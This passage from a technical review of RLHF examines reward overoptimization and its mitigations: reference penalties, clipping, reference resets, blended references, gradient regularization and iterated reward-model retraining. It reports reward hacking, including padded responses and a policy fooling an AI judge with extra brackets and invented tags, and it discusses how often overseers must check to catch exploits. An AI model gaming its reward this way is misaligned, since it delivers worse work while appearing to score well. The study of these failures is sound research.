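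Subtracting a multiple of this variance from the reward, or using the lowest of the five scores, made the reward more cautious. This reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the opposite setup from these experiments, with a reference term but no clipping or other limit on each update. It trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its objective comes from the reference penalty and contains both π_0 and β. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge their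 summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and Gao and colleagues' formula fit the results well. With weak reference terms, models often performed best after a quarter of the data.

A reference term may thus not prevent overoptimization if β is small. However, DPO is only loosely comparable to PPO, because it never samples from the policy during training, and Rafailov and colleagues cite an argument that its objective doesn't effectively enforce the KL constraint.

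### A verifier that makes mistakes

Programs that check answers can be wrong too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO training with a verifier that makes random mistakes. They describe the verifier by a single number,

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

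Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt incorrectly. For small steps, Rad and colleagues derive

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]² · C,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. C is a positive factor, at most 2, that depends on how the policy spreads its probability over different kinds of correct and incorrect solutions. Since everything except J is positive, the sign of J determines where training leads. If J is positive, p falls toward 0, and a noisier verifier only makes this slower. If J is negative, p rises toward 1.

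The clipping range ε doesn't appear in the equation. A step of size η changes the probability ratios by an amount proportional to η, so if η is much smaller than ε, the ratios stay inside the range and clipping never acts. Reweighting the old samples changes the update only by an amount proportional to η², which is negligible for small steps. In this model, then, clipping doesn't affect the direction of training or, to a first approximation, its speed.

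A reference penalty adds a second term,

−β · p(1 − p) · [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p_0/(1 − p_0))],

where p_0 is the initial policy's error rate. This term pulls p back toward p_0, and the pull gets stronger as the log-odds move away. For any β above zero, the two terms balance at exactly one value of p, and training settles there. The policy ends up with a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, where unpenalized training would have led to all of one or all of the other.

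Suppose the initial policy is right 12.8% of the time, the verifier has J = −0.1, and there is one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong one. If β is a tenth of η, accuracy settles at about 9%. If β is a hundredth of η, it settles at about 3.5%, and with β = 0 it falls to zero. With a perfect verifier, however, the penalty limits improvement, and accuracy would stop at about 94% if β were a tenth of η.

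When J is negative, the balance point always has a higher error rate than the initial policy, so no value of β makes training against such a verifier better than not training. Rad and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty for stability but warn against using it as a substitute for a good reward signal.

### The coding runs

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with a clipping range of 0.2 and no reference penalty. A test suite checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers randomly flipped some of the results. They ran every setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems.

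| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

Training with a verifier that accepted 60% of wrong programs and 50% of correct ones reduced accuracy to 0.16%, or about one problem in the held-out set, even though updates were clipped throughout.

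The runs changed in the direction the model predicts, but not at the predicted speed. According to the equation, p changes at a rate proportional to J and slows down as it approaches 0 or 1. The runs at J = −0.1 should therefore have moved more slowly than those at J = 0.3, but they lost 12.6 percentage points in the time the others took to gain 2 or 3. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer responses are part of the reason. As the policy got worse, it may have written more responses that exceeded the token limit, and the training software gave those a reward of zero even if the solution was heading the right way. This would make the effective J more negative than −0.1. The collapse may therefore have involved more than a gradual shift toward wrong programs.

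Rad and colleagues ran no experiment with a reference penalty, so their claim that it would have produced a stable mixture rests only on the equations. Their verifier was misleading from the first step, unlike the reward model in the length example. A reward model trained on π_0's outputs would have a positive J at first and might have a negative one later, once the policy writes answers unlike those that people compared. The equations allow J to change over time. In that case, p would fall until J reached zero and then rise, and nothing in the clipped update would change when p began to rise.

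### Narrower clipping and lower learning rates

One natural response to reward hacking is to make the per-update limit much stricter. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) come closest to testing this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and tracked the KL divergence from the reference policy and the divergence between successive policies. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with human-written ones. Some runs had a reference penalty, and others had an entropy bonus, an extra reward for responses to which the current policy assigns low probability. The entropy bonus doesn't involve π_0.

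Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with the reference penalty, but models of all three sizes quickly overoptimized without it. At 10⁻⁷, still without the penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and beat its starting point, and it did about equally well without the entropy bonus. The largest model was also stable at this rate. A lower learning rate can therefore be enough to keep training stable without the penalty in a run of limited length.

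The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün then narrowed the clipping range for this model to as little as 0.0001, 2,000 times narrower than the usual 0.2, but the policy still drifted from its starting point and eventually overoptimized.

Narrow clipping can fail in this way because every ratio starts at 1, so the first step on each batch is not clipped, however narrow the range is. If ε is small enough, that step can move most ratios out of the range.

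In the penalized runs, the divergence between successive policies stayed small and bounded, even when Çağatan and Akgün weakened the penalty so much that the policy eventually overoptimized.

The runs without a reference penalty don't isolate the effect of clipping, because the entropy bonus may also have pushed the policy away from π_0. The bonus grows as a response becomes less probable, so it doesn't tend to bring the policy back. When the researchers reversed its sign, the smallest model no longer overoptimized at the higher learning rate, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did. They also ran each setting only once, and they acknowledge that chance could partly explain why the middle-sized model was, oddly, the least stable.

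The KL divergence at which quality collapsed also varied between models. Values that were harmless for the smallest and largest models coincided with severe overoptimization in the middle-sized one, so a target tuned on one model may be wrong for another. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found that quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for two sizes of policy trained against the same proxy.

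### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to vary the per-update limit and the reference penalty independently while measuring both KL(π, π_0) and the true reward. Gao and colleagues varied only the penalty, and Rad and colleagues varied only the verifier. Çağatan and Akgün varied the clipping range, but only with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sweeps PPO's learning rate, but its plots show the reward over training, with no separate measure of the true reward.

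A suitable experiment would train policies at several clipping ranges, each with several penalty strengths including zero, and plot gold score against distance from π_0. If all the runs fell on one curve, narrower clipping would only slow the policy's movement along it, and the penalty would only determine where the policy stopped. If narrower clipping gave a higher gold score at the same distance, the effect that puzzled Gao and colleagues would be real, and slower drift alone couldn't explain it.

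## Moving or blending the reference point

Developers can change the reference policy during a run instead of always penalizing distance from π_0. They can replace the reference with a newer version of the policy every few hundred updates, or combine π_0 and π_old into one reference. These methods often improve training, but they weaken the constraint that keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which people checked the reward, and some remove it entirely.

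### Resets in long training runs

ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) is NVIDIA's recipe for training reasoning models over thousands of updates. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with programs computing the rewards. They combined PPO-style clipping with a reference penalty of β = 0.0001. They report that the penalty can dominate the objective as training goes on, so that the policy hardly changes. To fix this, they use a reference reset, in which they copy a recent version of the policy into the reference, bringing the penalty back to about zero, and restart the optimizer.

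Liu and colleagues reset the reference when scores on a validation set got worse or stopped improving. When they simply extended the first stage of training, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, scores improved again under the same settings. Over eight stages, the model gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from moving the reference. Each reset also restarted the optimizer, and several coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of samples per prompt. The penalty was also very weak, with a β of 0.0001. For rewards between 0 and 1, the 1/β bound given earlier would allow a divergence of 10,000 nats, though this is only a rough figure because GRPO rescales advantages. The ablations don't include a run that lowered β instead of resetting the reference.

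In NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the training to more than 3,000 steps. ProRL v2 resets the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or when the KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall. The stated purpose is again to stop an outdated reference from blocking useful change. ProRL v2 keeps the optimizer state at each reset, so restarting the optimizer can't explain its gains, but NVIDIA doesn't report a comparison with a fixed reference.

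*ARMOR* (2026) does make such a comparison for a method that stabilizes training with samples from an anchor policy. Replacing the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher peak performance than never replacing it. The quality of the anchor also mattered. Starting the method from a checkpoint whose performance had already dropped still improved performance, but starting from the best checkpoint gave a markedly better final model. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) used a reset together with a KL penalty late in training, when a model had to do nearly all its reasoning in a new language. Removing both at once hurt performance substantially, but this doesn't show how much each contributed.

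### How far the policy can move with resets

Suppose again that the reward model gives 0.01 for each extra token and that β = 0.1. With a fixed reference, the average answer settles at 140 tokens. If the developers then reset the reference to the current model, the same penalty lets the average grow by another 40 tokens, to 180. If they repeat the reset after every stage, the average reaches 380 tokens in the seventh stage and 420 in the eighth, where the reward model is rewarding padding. If each stage settles within its 200 steps, reaching 420 tokens takes 1,600 steps.

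In this example, the policy stays within 2 nats of its current reference but ends up 128 nats from π_0. A penalty with resets is therefore like a per-update limit in which each "update" lasts a few hundred steps. The guarantee based on reward errors among π_0's responses covers only the first stage. After that, the bound depends on reward errors among the new reference's responses, which people may not have checked.

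The rule for when to reset matters for the same reason. With a learned reward, a spike in KL divergence may mean the policy has found an exploit. Resetting the reference then returns the measured divergence to zero without moving the policy back. ProRL had some protection against this, because its rewards came from programs and the developers watched validation scores. Even so, in the third stage the model began repeating its answers and failing to end its responses. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward penalty for responses that didn't end properly.

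### Why a strong penalty with resets can work better than a weak one

The β/N identity implies that a strong penalty with resets should lead to the same policy as a weaker fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues show why the two can differ when training uses ordinary gradient steps. In the problem they constructed, a fixed penalty needs a β about as small as the shortfall in reward that the developers will accept, which is too weak to keep the policy from nearly losing the best response. With resets, β can stay large because each stage continues from where the last one stopped and requires only a small change. Gradient steps can make that change without losing the best response.

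Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the initial model finds a best response about once in six attempts. With β = 1, the theorem guarantees an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible after 249 stages, if training solves each stage accurately enough.

Huang and colleagues also analyze a simplified PPO without clipping, in which the penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch. For policies that adjust only a final layer on top of fixed features, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the accepted shortfall. With a fixed reference, the number of steps needed in the constructed problem grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Adding clipping reduces the sampling noise from large probability ratios but doesn't directly make the optimization easier.

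The penalty in this analysis is useful even if every gradient step uses fresh samples, with no old ones to reweight. Staying close to a recent policy therefore has a benefit beyond the one that motivated TRPO. But the proof, like the TRPO bound, covers only the reward the developers supply.

### Resets in preference training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) applied resets to DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* and called the result TR-DPO, for "trust region". DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response in a comparison, so probability moves to responses that aren't in the data.

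Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that once the training loss has flattened, training has difficulty reversing an earlier fall in the probability of good responses. For one comparison, let z be β times the increase in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Part of the loss's curvature is proportional to σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This product falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.018 at z = 4. Resetting the reference returns z to zero and restores the curvature.

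TR-DPO has a hard version, which copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals, and a soft version, which blends the policy's weights into the reference at every step. In tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the soft version did best when the policy contributed 50% to 60% of the blend. At 60%, π_0's share of the reference falls to about 0.01% after ten steps, so the reference is essentially an average of the last few policies.

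On Reddit summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO improved the win rate by 8.4% over DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report higher ratings from GPT-4 at the same KL divergence from the initial model, which suggests that distance from π_0 alone doesn't determine quality. However, Ackermann and colleagues found little benefit from TR-DPO on summarization with four models. Its win rates ranged from 1.4 percentage points below DPO's to 1.8 points above.

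DPO is also a mild test of resetting the reference model when the reward is unreliable. It trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so a reset doesn't lead to new responses that a reward model then scores wrongly.

### Penalizing distance from both policies

Blending keeps π_0 in the objective. He and colleagues, in their paper on unifying the two limits, maximize

advantage − β · [w · KL(π, π_0) + (1 − w) · KL(π, π_old)],

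where w is the share of the penalty that goes to π_0. They prove that this equals a single penalty of strength β toward a blended reference,

π_blend ∝ π_0^w · π_old^(1 − w).

The blended reference is a weighted geometric mean of the starting model π_0 and the latest policy π_old. If π_0 writes long answers 20% of the time and π_old writes them 50% of the time, an equal blend writes them 33% of the time. With a weight of w = 0.1 on π_0, the blend writes them 47% of the time, so the reference stays much closer to the latest policy.

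The blended reference moves during training, but it can't move away from π_0 indefinitely. As with magnetic mirror descent, the final policy depends only on the π_0 term and is the same as under an ordinary reference penalty of strength w · β. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that strength is 0.005, which is weak but not zero. (Elastic Reset, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, keeps π_0 involved differently. It periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its weights, then restarts the average from π_0.)

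He and colleagues argue that ordinary PPO with a reference penalty is too restrictive, because the policy has to stay close to both π_0 and π_old. As the two move apart, fewer policies are close to both. With blending, the policy can move further from one if it stays closer to the other. Their argument somewhat overstates the problem, since the policy in ordinary PPO can already move further from π_0 when the added reward outweighs the penalty.

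They tested the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model to be a helpful assistant. Dual-PPO replaces clipping with the penalty toward π_old, and Dual-PPO-Clip uses both. The table gives the strength of each penalty, which is β multiplied by its share.

| Method | Penalty toward π_0 | Penalty toward π_old | Clipping | Passes over each batch | Learning rate | Win rate over π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
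| PPO | 0.03 | none | yes | 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.87% |
| Dual-PPO | 0.006 | 0.014 | no | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.40% |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 0.009 | 0.001 | yes | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.37% |

The two-penalty methods won more often, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blending. Their penalties toward π_0 were three to five times weaker than PPO's, their learning rate was three times higher, and they went through each batch once instead of four times. Dual-PPO-Clip, which had the best result, put 90% of its penalty on π_0, so apart from these settings it was nearly ordinary PPO. He and colleagues also tried PPO with penalties from 0.01 to 0.1, which makes it less likely that the weaker penalty alone explains the gap.

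Qwen2-72B-Instruct both supplied the training rewards and judged these win rates, so a policy might also have won more often by learning to exploit that model's preferences.

### Removing the starting model from the blend

He and colleagues also developed DAR (Dual-regularized Advantage Regression), which pursues the same objective by supervised training on the policy's own responses. Each response gets the weight

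(π_0 / π_old)^w · exp(A/β),

so good responses count more, and responses that have become much more common than they were under π_0 count less. At w = 0.1, a response that is now 100 times as common as at the start gets 63% of the weight it would otherwise have. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DAR beat the initial model 92.4% of the time on average across three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Some of this advantage comes from the supervised form of the training, since a version that optimized the same two-penalty objective by reinforcement learning was unstable.

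In an ablation that bears directly on the difference between the two limits, He and colleagues kept β at 0.05 and lowered w. Performance improved and responses got longer as w fell. At w = 0, with no π_0 term left, the model wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked the token that marks the end. He and colleagues call this reward hacking.

Going from w = 0.1 to w = 0 removes a penalty of 0.005 toward π_0 and raises the penalty toward π_old only from 0.045 to 0.05. The per-update penalty was therefore at least as strong as before, but it didn't prevent the hacking. The weak penalty toward π_0 had apparently been enough to prevent it.

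However, DAR enforces the objective only approximately. It caps each response's weight at 20, and with w = 0 and β = 0.05, a response reaches the cap if its advantage is at least 0.15 standard deviations above average. The size of an update therefore depends more on the cap and the learning rate than on the penalty in the formula. A second judge's ratings of the long responses would also be useful.

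He and colleagues offer further evidence by plotting reward against KL divergence, where DAR gets more reward than other methods at the same divergence. But for DAR they plot the blended divergence, which at w = 0.1 is at most about a tenth of the policy's divergence from π_0, as long as the policy is close to π_old. The plots therefore don't show that DAR gets more reward at a given distance from the starting model.

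### Resets with a gold scorer

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on Reddit post summarization, in a setup similar to Gao and colleagues'. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the gold scorer. They trained the proxy on the gold scorer's labels for about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the initial policy. They then trained policies with a variant of GRPO, either keeping the reference fixed or resetting it every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold scorer preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

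| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably. The smaller Pythia model with resets did better than the larger one with a fixed reference. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already did best with a fixed reference, gained nothing.

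If the β/N identity held exactly, a weaker fixed penalty would have worked as well as the resets. Ackermann and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0.03 to 0.08 on Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets at the same KL divergence from the initial policy. They also compared a fixed penalty of 0.06 with resets at a penalty of 0.3. Under the identity, both should lead to the same policy after five stages. At step 1,200, the two runs had fairly similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

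This result is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty doesn't change the gold score at a given distance. Huang and colleagues' theory doesn't explain it either. Easier optimization should raise the reward used in training, but here the proxy rewards were similar and the gold rewards differed.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested keeping π_0 as the reference and lowering the penalty coefficient to β/i in stage i, which gives each stage the same theoretical optimum as with resets. This worked better than a constant penalty but not as well as resets. They suggest that a new reference keeps the policy near a good region found in the previous stage, which a weaker penalty toward π_0 doesn't do.

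Resets did less well against a fixed penalty on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences and judged the results. Resets had a slightly higher win rate than the fixed penalty for a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% versus 16.9%), but a lower one at 1.5 billion (27.1% versus 27.6%) and 3 billion (49.2% versus 52.8%).

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran the whole procedure three times, training a new reward model each time. Resets beat the fixed penalty by 42.4% to 38.5% with the most accurate reward model and did slightly worse with the other two. Three results are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that moving the reference is safer when the reward is more accurate.

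### The flat-optimum explanation

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets help by leading the policy to flat optima, where a small change to the policy's weights has little effect on the average proxy reward. The same change would greatly lower that reward at a sharp optimum.

Their argument connects sharpness to errors in the proxy. Small changes to the weights produce slightly different responses, so at a sharp optimum, very similar responses can get very different proxy scores. If the true reward of similar responses is nearly the same, most of that difference must be error. They make this precise with the inequality

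excess loss ≥ 2 · [σ(K) − σ(g)]² · P.

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences between the policy's responses than the true reward would. P is the probability that two sampled responses are similar but have proxy scores more than K apart. g is the largest possible difference between the true rewards of two such responses, and it must be smaller than K. With K = 2, g = 0.1 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.025. For comparison, a model that guesses at random has a total loss of 0.69.

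Training with small, noisy steps tends to drift toward flat regions after the reward has stopped rising. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew sharply after each reset and shrank once the reward had leveled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's loss on the policy's current responses fell along with it. A reset at that point could start the next stage in a region where the proxy was more accurate, which would also explain why longer stages generally worked better.

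The fall in the gradient is weak evidence by itself, because the gradient of a penalized objective shrinks whenever the policy nears convergence. The fall in the proxy reward model's loss is more informative, because it shows that the model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

The proof also relies on assumptions that don't fit language models well. It assumes that a response is a point in continuous space, which the policy samples from a normal distribution, and that there is a measure of similarity under which the true reward changes gradually. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure is hard to define for text. In mathematics, for example, changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong.

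They also point out that an optimum can be flat and still wrong. In the length example, if the reward model gives high scores to all answers of 400 to 500 tokens, a policy that writes 450 tokens is at a flat optimum, even though most of each answer is padding.

### An AI judge and a penalty on the gradient

If flatness is what matters, developers could aim for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues do this without a reference policy. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. They estimate the extra term by computing the gradient twice, at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones.

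They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward for correctness. In some runs a program checked the answer, and in others a language model with 1.5 billion parameters received the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the policy actually solved after training.

| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularization | Reference penalty | Gradient regularization |
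|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With an AI judge and no regularization, the share of problems the larger policy solved fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In such runs, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. A reference penalty prevented the collapse, but gradient regularization worked better. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one.

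The results for the larger policy come from single runs. Ackermann and colleagues also didn't tune the reference penalty for these tasks, and the runs with it used a lower learning rate than those with gradient regularization, so a better-tuned penalty might have come closer.

Gradient regularization did less well on the summarization task. On Pythia 1B, its best setting reached 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a fixed reference penalty and 78.1% for resets. If resets worked mainly by finding flat optima, a method that seeks them directly should achieve much of the same gain. Resets may therefore also help in another way, perhaps because each new reference keeps the policy near a good region, as Ackermann and colleagues suggested when explaining why the declining penalty failed.

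### What one update per batch implies

Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping could not have affected any of these runs, however narrow the clipping range.

The fall to 1.9% therefore shows that a policy can learn to exploit a judge through small steps. The learning rate was at most 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the researchers also limited the size of each gradient. A TRPO constraint, which can shrink even the first step on a batch, might have slowed the collapse, but these experiments didn't test one. Gao and colleagues' runs are more direct evidence about clipping, because the fall to 1.9% wasn't a case of clipping failing to restrain a policy whose updates kept reaching the limit.

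Ackermann and colleagues varied the interval between resets of the reference on Pythia 1B and found that longer intervals generally gave a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence from π_0. They settled on 200 steps because 400 took too much computation. Resetting before every step would make the penalty useless in this setup, because the policy would equal its reference whenever the optimizer computed the gradient, and the slope of the KL divergence is zero at that point. The penalty can act only after the policy has moved away from its reference, so the gains from resets depended on holding each reference fixed for many updates.

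## Checking the reward again as the policy moves

Resetting the reference policy does not change the reward model. A per-update limit can protect against a flawed reward if people also regularly rate the current policy's outputs and developers retrain the reward model on those ratings, because the limit then bounds how far the policy moves between checks.

### How often to check

Suppose each update moves the policy by at most δ nats and people check the reward after every m updates. In the worst case, all m updates point in the same direction, and by the quadratic rule the policy ends up about m²δ nats from the last one that people checked. If developers will tolerate τ nats, they need

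m ≤ √(τ/δ).

With τ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this allows 10 updates between checks, so a run of 3,900 updates would need about 390 checks. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, it would allow 100 updates between checks, but a consistent flaw in the reward produces updates that point in the same direction.

In the length example, 1 nat corresponds to about 28 tokens. People would see answers averaging 128 tokens at the first check and 156 at the second, and the average would not reach 400 until about the eleventh check. Padding would appear in some answers well before that, and people could mark it down. The earlier bounds on reward error apply with the last checked policy in place of π_0. If the errors on that policy's responses are light-tailed with σ = 0.1, the average error can rise by at most 0.14 before the next check, however far the policy is from π_0.

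This argument assumes that the per-update limit holds, which PPO's clipping doesn't ensure. Developers can avoid the problem by storing a copy of the last checked policy, measuring the current policy's divergence from it directly, and checking the reward again when that divergence reaches 1 nat.

It also assumes that the average KL divergence captures the change that matters. While the divergence stays within 1 nat, the probability of an exploit can rise from 0.1% to about 22%. A check of 200 responses would probably miss the exploit at 0.1% and almost certainly find it at 22%, but by then the policy would already have used it many times.

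Whether finding it that late is acceptable depends on the harm done in the meantime. Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so developers can collect new data and retrain before anything irreversible happens. The total shortfall compared with a model that does what its developers want should then grow no faster than ρ · L · √T, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do, L is the delay before a model trained on new data takes over, and T is the number of decisions. Doubling the delay doubles the bound, but the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. The bound requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. It also requires a correct objective at every retraining.

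### The gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their single-round law, R = d · (α − β_RL · ln d), to estimate what repeated retraining would gain. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Every round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k) · (α − β_RL · ln(d/k)) to the gold score. Adding up the k rounds gives

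R = d · (α − β_RL · ln d + β_RL · ln k),

so the gain over a single round is β_RL · d · ln k.

In the earlier example with α/β_RL = 3, the gold score had fallen back to zero at d ≈ 20. With four rounds, the score at that distance would be about 28 · β_RL, nearly four times the single-round peak of 7.4 · β_RL.

The α term is the same for any k. Gao and colleagues connect it with random noise in the reward model. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. A new reward model with as much noise has the same problem.

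The formula assumes that α and β_RL stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because ln k has no upper limit. With rounds of 1 nat, as in the 10-update example, d/k is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so R = α · d, which keeps rising with d. The formula predicts even higher reward for shorter rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail below some minimum distance, which they didn't determine, and 1 nat may already be too short.

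### Four rounds with a gold scorer

Developers were already retraining reward models in rounds in 2022. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the method to a project whose reward models were unreliable at high scores because few responses in the data were good enough to score that high. The project's developers collected comparisons of their best policies' responses, added them to the old data, and trained new reward models and policies. They also compared two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. Human raters preferred the policy trained using the set that included responses from improved models, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data.

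Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold scorer labeled pairs of answers, and PPO optimized the policy for 6,000 steps against a new reward model. The reference penalty was very weak, at β = 0.0001. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances. Improvement had slowed after the third round, however, and some overoptimization remained.

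Reward models trained on the pooled labels from all rounds did best. Some of that advantage comes from the larger dataset, but models trained only on the latest round's labels were also clearly better than the first round's models.

In these comparisons, the policy started again from π_0 in every round. Results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which leaves few different responses for later training to learn from.

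This failure is consistent with the k-round formula, because if a round runs long enough to lose everything it gained, further rounds of the same length add nothing. With rounds of 200 nats or more, the new labels came long after the policy had started to exploit the reward model. Restarting from π_0 made up for checking so late, but it discarded the previous round's training.

### Reweighting old labels

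New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on off-policy correction, tried to update the reward model without any. They retrained it on the original comparisons, giving each pair of responses y_1 and y_2 the weight

[π(y_1) · π(y_2)] / [π_0(y_1) · π_0(y_2)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as π_0 to produce each response, the comparison counts nine times as much. With unlimited data, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's outputs.

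Researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and also moved the reference policy each time. On Reddit summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, three stages of this raised the average win rate, as judged by a gold scorer, from 62.9% to 73.6%. In a separate single-seed comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, moving the reference alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from moving the reference.

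It is unclear how much of the rest came from the reweighting. Exact weights are very noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times as likely under the current policy then counts only about 1.4% more. Retraining also gives the reward model different random errors, which may help by itself, and the comparison includes no run where the reward model was retrained without the weights.

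Reweighting also can't supply information that the old labels lack. If nobody compared any 400-token answers, there are none to give more weight to.

Retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 samples worked less well than retraining every 100,000. Each retraining also restarted the network that PPO uses to estimate advantages, and Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the network's inaccurate early estimates caused the worse results. The finding may therefore not conflict with the advice to check often.

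### New labels in every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) avoid these restarts by adjusting the reward model a little after every batch. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human raters. They compared this method with collecting all labels on π_0's responses, and with retraining from scratch every 400 batches of 64 prompts. Adjusting after every batch and retraining periodically both did much better than using only labels on π_0's responses, and they note that periodic retraining helps more when it is done more often.

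Their best method also chose which responses to label. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulated rater compared the pair that an ensemble of 100 small reward predictors disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method performed as well as training on π_0's responses did with 200,000.

These runs come close to the case in the derivation, with small steps, frequent checks and no fixed reference, since the penalty measured distance from a moving average of the policy's own weights. But fresh labels alone didn't make training stable. Earlier versions of the method improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response.

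### Limits between checks in a deployed product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta updated the reward models along the way. After the public launch, it tested each new version in a week-long trial that compared engagement between randomly chosen groups of users. Seven of the eight versions tested this way increased engagement, which was the company's goal but may differ from what is good for users.

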